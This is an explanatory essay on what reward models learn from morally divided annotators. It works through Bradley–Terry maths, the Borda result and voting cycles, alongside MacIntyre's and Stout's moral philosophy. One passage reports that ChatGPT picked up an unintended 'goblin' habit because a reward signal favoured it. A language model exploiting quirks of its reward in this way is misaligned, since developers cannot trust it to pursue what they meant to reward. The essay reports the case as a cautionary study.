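# Do reward models trained on many people's moral comparisons learn a shared moral language or an incoherent average?

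## What reward models are and why it is unclear what they learn from moral disagreement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to answers from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show pairs of answers to people called annotators, ask which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the reward model until its scores match the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. On many tasks, such as judging whether a summary matches its source, annotators mostly agree, so the reward model has a clear standard to learn. Moral questions are harder because annotators often judge them by conflicting standards.

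Suppose two annotators compare two answers to the question of whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient die at the patient's request. One answer argues that the law should allow it, with safeguards. The other argues that doctors should refuse and should offer better palliative care. The first annotator picks the permissive answer because she believes a competent adult has authority over her own life. The second picks the restrictive answer because he believes no one may end a human life, even their own. Both read carefully and chose sincerely. This is a contested case because they disagree over standards, and more care would not bring them to agree. The developer puts both choices into the same training set, and it is unclear what a model trained on them learns about assisted dying.

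### From comparisons to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers begin with prompts, the questions and requests users might type. A language model writes two or more answers to each prompt. An annotator then marks the better of two answers, which makes one pairwise comparison. Developers ask for comparisons because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write rules for one.

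A comparison is usually recorded as a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The record leaves out who the annotator was and why they made that choice. These facts, which affect the choices but never reach the reward model, are called hidden context. In the assisted-dying case, the hidden context includes nearly everything of moral interest, because the two annotators disagree about who has authority over a life and the record shows only which answer each picked.

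Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a very large body of text (the base model). They add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, then adjust the whole model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones.

In the last step, developers use the scores to train a language model. They reward it for high-scoring answers and subtract a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The language model can pick up anything that scores well, including things nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to give higher scores to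 answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers outside that setting. OpenAI does not say whether human comparisons lay behind this signal, so the case is evidence only about the last step of training. A moral slant in the scores could spread to the language model in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

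### One scale for everyone

The usual formula for fitting scores to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling. With r(a) for the score of answer a, and exp(x) for the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, it reads:

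P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Suppose the permissive answer on assisted dying scores 2 and the restrictive answer scores 1. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the permissive answer is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is.

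Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. At scores of 2 and 1, the annotator who chose the permissive answer adds a penalty of 0.31 and her colleague adds 1.31, for a total of 1.63. If the two answers score the same, each annotator adds 0.69 and the total falls to 1.39, the lowest possible. So the best fit to one choice each way is a tie. Taken as a verdict, a tie means that the two answers are equally good, which neither annotator believes.

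The same tie could have resulted if both annotators had chosen at random, or if the two answers had differed only in punctuation, so these two records alone can't show whether the annotators were in deep moral conflict or indifferent.

The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying value, the same for everybody, and that people disagree because they perceive it with random error. Halpern and colleagues describe annotators under this assumption as interchangeable, and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), they depend on a single number for each answer, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who the annotator is. The guide adds that these assumptions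 often fail in practice.

For many tasks the picture is a fair approximation. If nine annotators out of ten mark the same summary as more accurate, the tenth has probably missed something, and averaging over many people cancels such mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious about preference data in general, describing the choices as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and a particular cultural background, and noting that two reasonable annotators may disagree. In the assisted-dying case, the annotators disagree without anyone having made a mistake, so averaging has no errors to cancel. A developer can still fit the formula to the data and get scores, but those scores now settle a dispute. Halpern and colleagues make this point by calling reward modelling a form of preference aggregation, closer to an election than to a measurement.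 They show that under ideal conditions it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

Exact ties are rare with more than a handful of annotators, and the last step of training can turn a near-tie into a strong preference for one answer. In the idealised case, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the language model initially gives the permissive and the restrictive answer equally often, and their scores differ by 0.1, which corresponds to annotators splitting about 52 to 48. With β at 1, the trained model gives the favoured answer about 52% of the time, close to the annotators' split. With β at 20, it gives that answer 88% of the time, and a user who asked the question would see little sign that the annotators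 had been almost evenly divided.

Real reward models use one network to score every answer to every prompt, so comparisons about abortion, suicide or patients' rights also change the scores of answers about assisted dying. What the base model learned before reward training affects those scores too. When annotators are almost evenly split between two answers, these influences may well determine which one scores higher.

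### MacIntyre's fragments

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre raised a similar worry long before reward models existed. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that modern moral talk consists of fragments of lost traditions. The book opens with an allegory, which the essay *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells. After a series of environmental disasters, the public turns on the natural sciences, burns down laboratories and kills physicists. A later generation tries to revive science from the scraps that remain. They use the old vocabulary with confidence, but they have lost the theories that gave the words their sense. MacIntyre thinks something similar has happened to morality. Most people still use words such as "duty" and "virtue", but they have lost the worked-out account of what a human life is for, Aristotle's above all, in which those words once had a place.

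MacIntyre uses this to explain why public arguments over abortion, just war or capital punishment never seem to end. Each side reasons well enough from its own premises, but the premises come from different sources. One of his examples, quoted in Chow's *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*, contrasts two political philosophers, John Rawls, who starts from what people need, and Robert Nozick, who starts from what they are entitled to. MacIntyre finds no common measure for weighing need against entitlement. He expected readers to object that a catastrophe on this scale would be in the history books. He replied that academic history is itself a product of the period after the catastrophe, and that its habit of neutrality about values hides the damage.

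The parallel with pooled comparisons is close. When an annotator makes a choice about assisted dying, the training set records the choice but not the reasoning behind it. Thousands of such choices, from people with different moral educations, are used to train one network, which can then produce fluent moral prose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes *After Virtue* as a diagnosis of a "culture of emotivism". Emotivism is the theory that a moral judgment only expresses the speaker's preference or attitude. MacIntyre thought the theory was wrong about what moral words mean but uncomfortably accurate about how people now use them. A preference dataset in effect applies this theory, because it records "this is wrong" and "I like this one better" in the same way.

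If MacIntyre is right, though, part of the incoherence exists before training starts. A single annotator may judge assisted dying by consent one day and by the sanctity of life the next, and a reward model that reproduced her choices perfectly would be incoherent too. By contrast, if two annotators each apply one standard consistently, any incoherence comes from pooling their judgments.

Chow credits the book with changing how he thinks about morality but does not accept all of MacIntyre's diagnosis. A review in The New York Review of Books notes that modern liberal societies generally accept that moral principles are plural, and that this acceptance is itself a common ethos. This is a real difficulty for the view that modern morality is only fragments, since people who share rules for living with disagreement share quite a lot.

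Training a reward model on many people's moral comparisons has two main possible results. The model may recover a common moral language contained in the comparisons. The philosopher Jeffrey Stout has called this sort of language, which develops between traditions and which people can live by, a moral creole. Or the model may learn an incoherent average, a pooled set of verdicts that no annotator holds and no consistent moral standard would produce.

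A reward model may also get some of its preferences from its base model rather than from the annotators. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models and found social stereotypes similar to those in language models. The finding alone does not show whether these stereotypes came from the base models and survived the extra training, or came from annotators who shared them.

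### What developers train on in 2026

This matters today because developers still use human comparisons, now alongside long written statements of how a model should behave and judgments that models make themselves.

Google's disclosure is the plainest. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" among the material for post-training, the stage that follows learning from bulk text. Google (2026) also reports using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to align its models with its written content safety policies.

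The written document has the larger role at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, a long public text on how the company wants its models to act. The card also states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In January 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Some of Anthropic's comparisons therefore come from a model applying the constitution.

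OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI planned to use it as guidelines for the people who give feedback in training, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. By March 2026, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the document had become a training target, though OpenAI had no single method for teaching all of it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, and says that reasoning helps it follow the company's policies. The card's account of training does not mention human comparisons, but it is only a couple of paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped them.

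None of these documents gives the proportions. Google and Anthropic still seem to use pooled human choices as one part of training, but they probably rely on them less for moral questions than they did a few years ago.

Written principles do not resolve the two annotators' dispute. A model's ranking can go through the same Bradley–Terry formula as a person's. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by aggregating principles, and that somebody must still decide what happens when the principles conflict. If a constitution has nothing definite on assisted dying, the model that ranks the two answers has to rely on what it already learned, so the base model again influences the ranking.

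OpenAI acknowledges that its models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It was pleasantly surprised during the drafting that staff often reached real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. This is slight evidence that reward models could learn a shared moral language. But these staff were colleagues at one company who could argue with each other and had a document to finish. Annotators normally choose alone and have no room to record their reasons.

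## Stout's moral creole and the example of human rights

Jeffrey Stout, a philosopher of religion at Princeton, published *Ethics after Babel* in 1988, partly as a reply to MacIntyre's claim that modern moral talk consists of fragments. The title refers to the Genesis story in which God confuses the languages of people building a tower to heaven. According to EBSCO's *Ethics After Babel by Jeffrey Stout*, Stout agrees with MacIntyre that people now argue in many different moral languages, but he doesn't think this makes moral argument futile. He also doesn't want to return to a single tradition. In *After Babel*, a friendly review, the theologian Placher (1989) quotes Stout's description of the mood of critics like MacIntyre as "terminal wistfulness". These critics regret the loss of common values, but they are not willing to reimpose medieval society and don't join the Amish.

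If Stout is right, comparisons pooled from people with different moral educations may contain a language that a reward model could learn.

### How much agreement a disagreement needs

Stout takes his main argument from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Michael Quirk explains the argument in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism* and largely accepts it, but he concludes less from it than Stout does.

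Suppose an interpreter learning an unknown language guesses that a certain word means "wrong", but the speakers apply it to bread, rain and good manners, and never to murder or betrayal. It is far more likely that the interpreter has mistranslated the word than that these people have bizarre moral beliefs. Davidson argues more generally that an interpreter can work out what foreign words mean only by assuming that most of what the speakers believe is true, a rule philosophers call the principle of charity. If their beliefs about "wrong" differed from ours across the board, we would have no reason to translate the word as "wrong". So people who really disagree about whether something is wrong must already agree about a great deal of what wrongness involves.

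The two annotators who disagree about assisted dying fit this description. Both presumably think that killing a patient who wants to live is murder, that pain is bad and that a doctor should not lie about a prognosis. Without shared beliefs like these, they would not be disagreeing about the ethics of medicine.

Stout infers that no moral disagreement is hopeless in principle. If one side lacks a concept that the other relies on, it can learn the concept and then adopt or reject it. According to Quirk, Stout calls this process "hermeneutic enrichment" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation).

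Stout adds that modern societies share many platitudes, moral statements so widely accepted that people seldom make them. Placher quotes some of his examples: nuclear destruction would be bad, the murderer Charles Manson is no model for the young, and torturing innocent people for fun is abhorrent. Stout is a little more careful about religious toleration, saying that "most of us" prefer it to restarting the wars of religion.

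Davidson's argument guarantees some common ground, but not on any particular question. Two people can share ten thousand beliefs about right and wrong, yet none that would settle a question about assisted dying. *Meaning after Babble* (1996) accepts that people can communicate moral claims across communities, but objects to Stout's attempt to defend this by looking for a prohibition that everybody recognises. Its own evidence is the long history of translation and missionary work, in which one people has successfully told its "good news" to another.

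Reward models can easily learn moral platitudes. Nearly every annotator will reject an answer that praises torture, so the model will score it far below the alternative. It is harder to know whether people share anything that extends to contested cases.

### Pidgin, creole and Esperanto

People who have no common language but must trade or work together often develop a pidgin, which has a small vocabulary and simple grammar and is nobody's mother tongue. If a community keeps using the pidgin and children grow up speaking it, it expands into a creole, which can do whatever other languages do. Tok Pisin took roughly this path, starting on nineteenth-century plantations, and is now one of Papua New Guinea's official languages. Esperanto, by contrast, was designed by one man, L. L. Zamenhof, who published it in 1887 in the hope that people everywhere would learn it.

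Stout applies these terms to moral vocabularies and, in Quirk's account, describes the language of human rights as a well-entrenched creole that works across many different conceptions of the good. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all say that a prisoner has a right not to be tortured, though each will explain the right differently. The comparison with a creole implies that people can learn to think in the language of rights, as well as use it with outsiders. Some of them may describe cruelty by the state as a violation of rights before they have any theory of what rights are.

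Stout jokingly calls theories such as Kant's "Moral Esperanto". Alan Donagan, a Kantian, objected in his London Review of Books review of Stout's book. According to Donagan, Stout calls a moral vocabulary artificial if it contains technical terms, so a student of Kant is learning an Esperanto. Donagan replied that Kant's terms don't form a separate language, because they get their sense from the rest of German. He seems to be right about that. "Human dignity", one of the expressions he defends, is now ordinary vocabulary in arguments about human rights. Philosophers' terms can pass into common speech, so the difference between Esperanto and creole probably lies in who ends up using the words. The principles that AI companies write for their models start out much closer to Esperanto.

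How far human rights has become a living creole is partly an empirical question. Michael Ignatieff reports in *Human Rights, Global Ethics, and the Ordinary Virtues* that scholars working with survey data broadly conclude that it remains an "elite discourse", spoken by lawyers, advocates, victims' groups and bureaucrats but mostly not by the wider public. By the linguists' definitions, that would make it closer to a pidgin or a professional jargon. But Ignatieff is concerned with whether rights language wins public support for refugees and for aid to strangers abroad. Even if it doesn't, people could still use it fluently to talk about how the police or a hospital treats them.

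Other writers worry about how the language of human rights affects the people who adopt it. The theologian Stanley Hauerwas grants that talk of rights is useful, but he thinks that relying on it too heavily drives out more direct moral descriptions and leaves people worse at making moral distinctions. The anthropologist Bibeau also uses the word "creole" in *Toward a Creolized Ethics*, where he discusses scholars who show that different cultures' systems of ethics and law have no common measure and that globalisation mixes them anyway. He observes that the doctrine of human rights tends to be imposed on every country. That imposition may make the comparison with creoles more apt than Stout might like, since many creoles developed on slave plantations, and the existence of a shared moral language does not show that its speakers met on equal terms.

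Stout also borrows the French word "bricolage", meaning odd jobs or do-it-yourself, for the way people build moral languages. Donagan quotes his explanation that bricoleurs take "collections of assorted odds and ends" and put some of them together for the purposes of the moment. Andrejč (2021), in *Religiozni moralni jeziki, sekularnost in hermenevtična nepravičnost*, connects this with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of language to an old city, a maze of little streets and squares with houses from many periods, surrounded by straight new suburbs. Nobody planned such a city as a whole. Andrejč lists what a typical European moral language contains, from Plato, the Stoics and the Bible to Kant, socialism and modern psychology.

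MacIntyre saw much the same moral inheritance as wreckage. Stout's best evidence that people can build something from it is Martin Luther King. EBSCO's article describes how King's 1963 speech "I Have a Dream" joined the biblical language of a promised land to the Declaration of Independence's language of freedom and equality. King chose the pieces and could explain how they fitted together. Training a reward model also combines pieces of many traditions, but nobody chooses which pieces to keep, and the annotators never see the result of combining their choices.

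### Stout's consensus and Rawls's

John Rawls, the political philosopher whom MacIntyre used as an example, thought people with conflicting outlooks could live under common principles through what he called an overlapping consensus. They agree on principles of justice, and each supports them for reasons that come from their own religion or philosophy. One citizen may defend freedom of worship because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and another because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that a shared basis for justifying institutions cannot be stable if it rests on self-interest or group interest alone. A truce that each side keeps only while it benefits therefore falls short of an overlapping consensus, in which each side has moral reasons to keep the agreement even if it becomes strong enough to break the terms.

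In a passage that Donagan quotes, Stout describes "a widely-shared but self-limiting consensus on the highest good achievable". He calls this consensus a provisional *telos*, the Greek word for an end or purpose, and says it justifies a tolerance foreign to the classical theological tradition. Stout's idea is close to Rawls's, but Rawls's consensus covers principles of justice and leaves the question of the good life to each citizen, while Stout's is a modest and revisable consensus about the good. "Self-limiting" probably means that the consensus includes agreement on how far to press for further agreement.

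Rawls and Stout also disagree about the reasons citizens should give in public. Andrejč explains that Rawls wanted citizens to justify their public positions without depending on a complete religious or philosophical doctrine. Stout would encourage them to give their religious reasons, listen to other people's, and argue with opponents from the opponents' own premises. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, since Ryan (2014) defends Rawls against Stout in *Stout, Rawls, and the idea of public reason*, arguing that Rawls's scheme depends on a rich culture of deliberation in which people can put forward every form of reasoning.

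Pairwise comparisons suit Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus better than Stout's moral creole. An overlapping consensus requires people to share verdicts but not reasons, and the comparisons record only verdicts. If a Catholic and a utilitarian both reject an answer that defends torture, the reward model can learn the verdict they share. But the records would look the same if the two had agreed by accident, or if one of them was just following the annotation guidelines. Stout's hope for the harder disputes depends on people hearing each other's reasons, which the comparisons leave out.

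### Donagan on abortion

Donagan's main objection is that bricolage fails in just the disputes that make moral diversity a problem. He doesn't object to Stout's social criticism, but he notes that most of it avoids the issues that morally divide Western societies. The exception is abortion, where Stout compares the disagreement to one among cosmologists over the origin of the universe. In his view, it isn't clear what will settle either dispute, but neither seems impossible in principle to resolve rationally.

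Donagan calls this comparison false. Cosmologists share the relevant physics and chemistry and disagree because they lack observations. In the abortion dispute, both sides are confident that they already have the principles they need, and Donagan knows of nobody who thinks more medical information would make a difference. That leaves only investigating the principles themselves, which Donagan thinks Stout has ruled out as an attempt to climb above all moral languages. So the bricoleur has only the principles and arguments that the two sides have already used. Some of these conflict, and nothing the bricoleur builds from them has the support of them all.

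"Ending the life of a fetus is always wrong" and "a woman may always end her pregnancy if she chooses" are contrary statements, meaning that they cannot both be true but may both be false. An argument that uses both as premises gives no real support to any conclusion, because in standard logic inconsistent premises entail every conclusion. A bricoleur who drops one of the principles has taken a side. If the bricoleur instead weakens both, perhaps by allowing abortion early in pregnancy and restricting it later, the new principles are consistent, but neither side has accepted them, so the bricoleur can't appeal to the authority of the originals.

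Stout answers Donagan and Hauerwas in a postscript to the expanded edition of 2001, which Stout's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists and whose jacket text Open Library reproduces. The 1988 book already contains material for a reply. In the passage Donagan quotes, the bricoleur puts only *some* of the odds and ends together, so Stout never promised a result that all of them would support. People's principles can also change. Placher summarises Stout's account of how liberalism arose in part after the religious wars of the sixteenth century, when people asked whether they could agree on enough to stop killing each other. Andrejč describes a similar shift in seventeenth-century England, which was still firmly Christian but had so many readings of the Bible in circulation that nobody could use it to settle public disputes. People had to find a way to settle them that did not depend on agreement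 about God's will. If each side at first held that the state must enforce the true religion, toleration did not follow from their combined principles, yet many of their descendants came to believe in it.

This is a good answer to Donagan for societies. It also shows how much Stout's remedy requires, since the change in England took a civil war and several generations. Annotators who label answers for a few weeks are unlikely to revise their principles on abortion, so a reward model trained on their choices learns the principles they already hold.

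Donagan also describes bricoleurs as people who assemble an answer in whatever way they expect will win their contemporaries' approval. He meant this as an insult to Stout's method, but it is close to a literal description of reward modelling.

### Quirk on "Slavery is wrong"

Quirk accepts that people in modern societies share platitudes and a vocabulary of rights, but he doubts that these can settle moral disputes. In his account, people resolve such disputes by moving from particular judgments to more general principles that both sides accept, then asking which judgment those principles support. The method fails if the principles are too general. For example, someone might condemn a terrorist attack on an unjust regime by appealing to the rule that one may not do evil to promote good. A defender of the attack can accept the rule and answer that killing people who passively support a tyranny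 isn't evil.

"Slavery is wrong", one of Stout's examples of a platitude, has the same defect. Everyone agrees with it, but people can still disagree about what slavery is and whether a given practice counts. Quirk observes that disputes about rights concern a right's range and application, and seldom whether it exists. In the assisted-dying case, both annotators can use the language of human rights. One appeals to the right to life and the other to a right to decide how one's own life ends, and their shared vocabulary does little to bring them closer to agreement.

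Quirk therefore argues that people need "middle-level agreement", a loose but substantial consensus on principles specific enough to guide judgment about a kind of case. His examples are that "abortions after the first trimester are always *prima facie* wrong" (wrong unless something outweighs the objection) and that military strategies built on systematically harming noncombatants are unjust. People without such principles can sometimes still apply a general rule to a case without argument, because they share enough trained judgment. Quirk takes this idea from Wittgenstein, who called it agreement in judgment, and from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that understanding rests on habits and skills that nobody can write out completely as beliefs or rules.

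Stout replies, in Quirk's account, that people can settle questions of interpretation during a debate, rather than before it, by learning from each other's vocabularies. Quirk agrees that this is possible, but only among people who hold their own view as true and are also willing to give it up if a rival view does better in argument. He thinks liberal societies discourage this attitude because they treat the best way to live as a question that the public cannot and should not settle.

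Quirk admits that his disagreement with Stout is "largely an empirical one" and that his evidence is anecdotal. He cites a study of corporate managers whose working rule was to please the boss, and a pollster's finding that Americans often voted for their economic interests against their own convictions about justice. Both are evidence that people fail to act on their beliefs, not that they lack specific beliefs in common. The language of human rights is also not quite as thin as "Slavery is wrong" suggests, since human-rights treaties consist largely of rules about what governments must and must not do. Stout claims less than his critics imply. Quirk quotes him conceding, "I have not demonstrated that our linguistic ecosystem is viable", and allowing that a society could agree enough for rational moral argument and still be too vicious to live well.

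Quirk's objection applies to reward models in reverse, because his citizens have general principles but can't agree on cases, while a reward model starts with verdicts on cases and no principles. This makes Dreyfus's point about skills partly encouraging. Quirk mentions failed attempts to program a cultural background into computers as explicit beliefs, but a reward model doesn't need them because it learns from examples, somewhat as an apprentice does. If annotators share a trained sense of what counts as cruelty, the model has a fair chance of learning it from their choices, even if none of them could define it. But more examples won't supply a shared sense of when a doctor may end a life if the annotators don't have one.

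### Three tests for a reward model

Stout, Donagan and Quirk were all writing about societies, and none of them proposed a test for a machine-learning model. The three questions below adapt their dispute to that purpose, and neither Stout nor his critics should be blamed for them:

- **Acceptance:** would each camp accept the model's verdicts?
- **Coherence:** could someone hold the standard behind those verdicts?
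- **Extension:** does that standard extend to new cases in a way people can follow?

A model that passed all three tests on contested cases would have learned something like a creole, but its verdicts could still be wrong. Placher quotes Stout's view that torturing innocents is wrong "whether we recognize it or not". On that view, an entire community can share a moral language and still make false moral judgments in it.

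Accepting an answer is a weaker condition than preferring it. An annotator who favours assisted dying and one who opposes it need not think the top-scoring answer is the best one, but both should find it a reasonable thing for an assistant to tell a patient's family. A high score is weak evidence that both accept the answer, because an answer can score well when a large group loves it and a small group finds it intolerable. The test requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, which is normally part of the hidden context.

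The coherence test follows from Donagan's objection. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia signed a request for assisted dying years ago. Three annotators all think that a doctor may act on the request if, and only if, an earlier written request is enough and she was competent when she signed it. They judge as follows:

| | Is an earlier request enough? | Was she competent? | May the doctor act? |
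|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them, a pattern that students of voting call the discursive dilemma. If a developer turned each column into a comparison between a "yes" answer and a "no" answer, every comparison would split two to one. The Bradley–Terry model would fit these splits best by scoring the majority's answer 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher each time. A user who asked all three questions would then get a set of verdicts that none of the annotators holds and that nobody could hold without contradiction. A real network might avoid this contradiction because of what it has learned elsewhere, but the comparisons would still push it towards the contradiction.

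In the extension test, which comes from Quirk, people see a sample of the model's verdicts and predict its verdicts on cases they haven't seen. Those who predict well have grasped the standard, even if they can't state it as a rule, so the test allows for Quirk's point about skills. If people do little better than chance, they can't argue with the standard or rely on it.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. A model that always followed the strictest view of the sanctity of life would be coherent and easy to predict, but many annotators would reject its verdicts. A list of compromises negotiated case by case might be acceptable to every camp but give no guidance about the next case.

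People who agree for different reasons are particularly likely to disagree on new cases. Suppose all the training comparisons concern patients who want to live, and both annotators reject every answer that lets a doctor kill a patient. She rejects these answers because the patient has not consented, and he rejects them because he believes nobody may end a human life. Then a user asks about a patient who wants to die, and the two standards give opposite verdicts. The training comparisons fit both standards equally well, so which one the reward model follows probably depends on its base model.

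## A worked example: one hundred annotators and a question about assisted dying

Suppose a developer asks one hundred annotators whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient die, and shows them four answers. Three give a firm verdict and the fourth does not:

- A: a doctor may help any competent adult who asks, because people have authority over their own lives.
- B: a doctor must always refuse, because no one may end a human life.
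- C: a doctor may help only after judging that nothing else will relieve the patient's suffering.
- D: an account of these three views and the reasons for each, with no verdict.

The annotators belong to three camps, and everyone in a camp ranks the answers the same way. The numbers are invented.

| Camp | Annotators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 34 | A | D | B | C |
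| Sanctity of life | 33 | B | D | C | A |
| Relief of suffering | 33 | C | D | A | B |

Each camp's ranking follows from its values. The autonomy camp puts C last because its members would rather live under a total ban than let doctors decide whose suffering is bad enough. The sanctity camp prefers C to A because fewer patients would die under C. The relief camp puts B last because a ban leaves some people in agony. All three camps put D second.

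If annotators always choose according to their rankings, and the developer collects a very large number of comparisons spread evenly over the six possible pairs, the reward model learns an order that can be calculated exactly.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

An answer's Borda score is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to another answer from the set. Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda score when it has unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for data with hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Halpern and colleagues trace the key step to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

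The proof takes four steps:

1. Take a single pair of answers, a and b. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer a, and let q be the share that the model predicts from the two scores. The average penalty for this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). If a's score goes up slightly, this penalty changes at the rate q − p. Raising the score helps when the model underestimates a and hurts when it overestimates a.
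2. Add up these rates over all the answers that a meets. At the best fit, no small change to a's score can reduce the total penalty, so the differences q − p must add up to zero. This means that the average share the model predicts for a equals the average share a really won, which is its Borda score.
3. Now suppose a has a higher score than b. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a larger share for a than for b against every other answer, and more than half for a when the two meet. So a's predicted average is higher than b's, and by step 2 its Borda score is higher too.
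4. If a and b have equal scores, the same reasoning gives them equal Borda scores. The two orders are therefore identical.

If one answer wins every comparison, the best-fitting score for it is infinite. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof also covers that case.

The theorem describes ideal conditions. In real datasets an answer may appear in only one comparison, and a single network scores every answer to every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result needs unrestricted reward functions. Halpern and colleagues describe what can happen when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases every annotator prefers one answer to another, and the fitted model still scores the preferred answer lower. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and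 those that count for more in the total penalty can pull the weights the wrong way for the unanimous pair. Later work found the same failure in richer kinds of model. The Borda order is therefore a baseline for what training does with disagreement, and a real reward model may depart from it.

### An order that nobody holds

The rankings give the following results, where each cell shows the share of annotators who prefer the answer on the left:

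| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 66% | 67% | 67% | – | 0.667 |
| A | – | 67% | 34% | 34% | 0.450 |
| B | 33% | – | 67% | 33% | 0.443 |
| C | 66% | 33% | – | 33% | 0.440 |

D wins by a wide margin although nobody ranks it first. The model learns the order D, A, B, C, which none of the hundred annotators holds. A comes ahead of B and C only because the autonomy camp has one more member than each of the others.

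Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares gives D a score about 0.69 higher than the other three answers, whose scores are within about 0.03 of one another. The fitted scores correctly predict that about two thirds of annotators prefer D to each of the others. They fit comparisons among the other three poorly, predicting that 50.5% of annotators prefer A to B when the real figure is 67%.

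The reason is a majority cycle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about two to one, even though every annotator is consistent. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. The formula therefore gives the three verdicts nearly equal scores, although about a third of the annotators rank each verdict first and another third rank it last.

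It is unclear how common such cycles are on moral questions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, but that result concerns preferences in general, and moral opinions may be more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities cannot form a cycle if people agree on how to arrange the options along a line and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. Opinion on assisted dying might well fit such a line, running from strict to permissive. The example has a cycle because the autonomy camp objects to C for reasons unrelated to strictness.

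### Two readings of the neutral answer

D's victory can be seen as a good result, because every camp prefers D to both of the verdicts that camp rejects, and D beats each rival by a clear majority. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable options, so it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Rawls's citizens, who support common principles for their own separate reasons, might accept D in the same way. An annotator from any camp could also think that a chatbot talking to a frightened family should explain the arguments and leave the decision to them.

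On the other reading, D wins because it avoids the question the annotators were asked, which is what a doctor may do. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the Borda rule favors bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this to chatbots, suggesting that they can come to feel like "the safe average" because of the statistics of the training formula and not only because developers trained them to be cautious. If so, a chatbot's even-handedness about euthanasia is weak evidence that its annotators value even-handedness.

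No annotator holds the learned order, so it meets half of the definition of an incoherent average. It does not meet the other half, because someone could hold it consistently. A person who believes that an assistant should not take sides and, failing that, should lean towards autonomy would rank the answers D, A, B, C.

Comparisons cannot settle which reading is right because they do not record how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. Suppose the annotators could rate answers from 0 to 10. In one case, everybody rates their favourite 10, D 9, their third choice 1 and their last choice 0. D averages 9, and A, B and C each average less than 4. In another case, everybody rates D 1 and their third choice 0.5, with the other ratings unchanged. Now D averages 1, while A, B and C each average about 3.5. Everyone likes D almost as much as their favourite in the first case, but barely more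 than their third choice in the second. The rankings are identical in both cases, so the comparisons and the learned scores are identical too.

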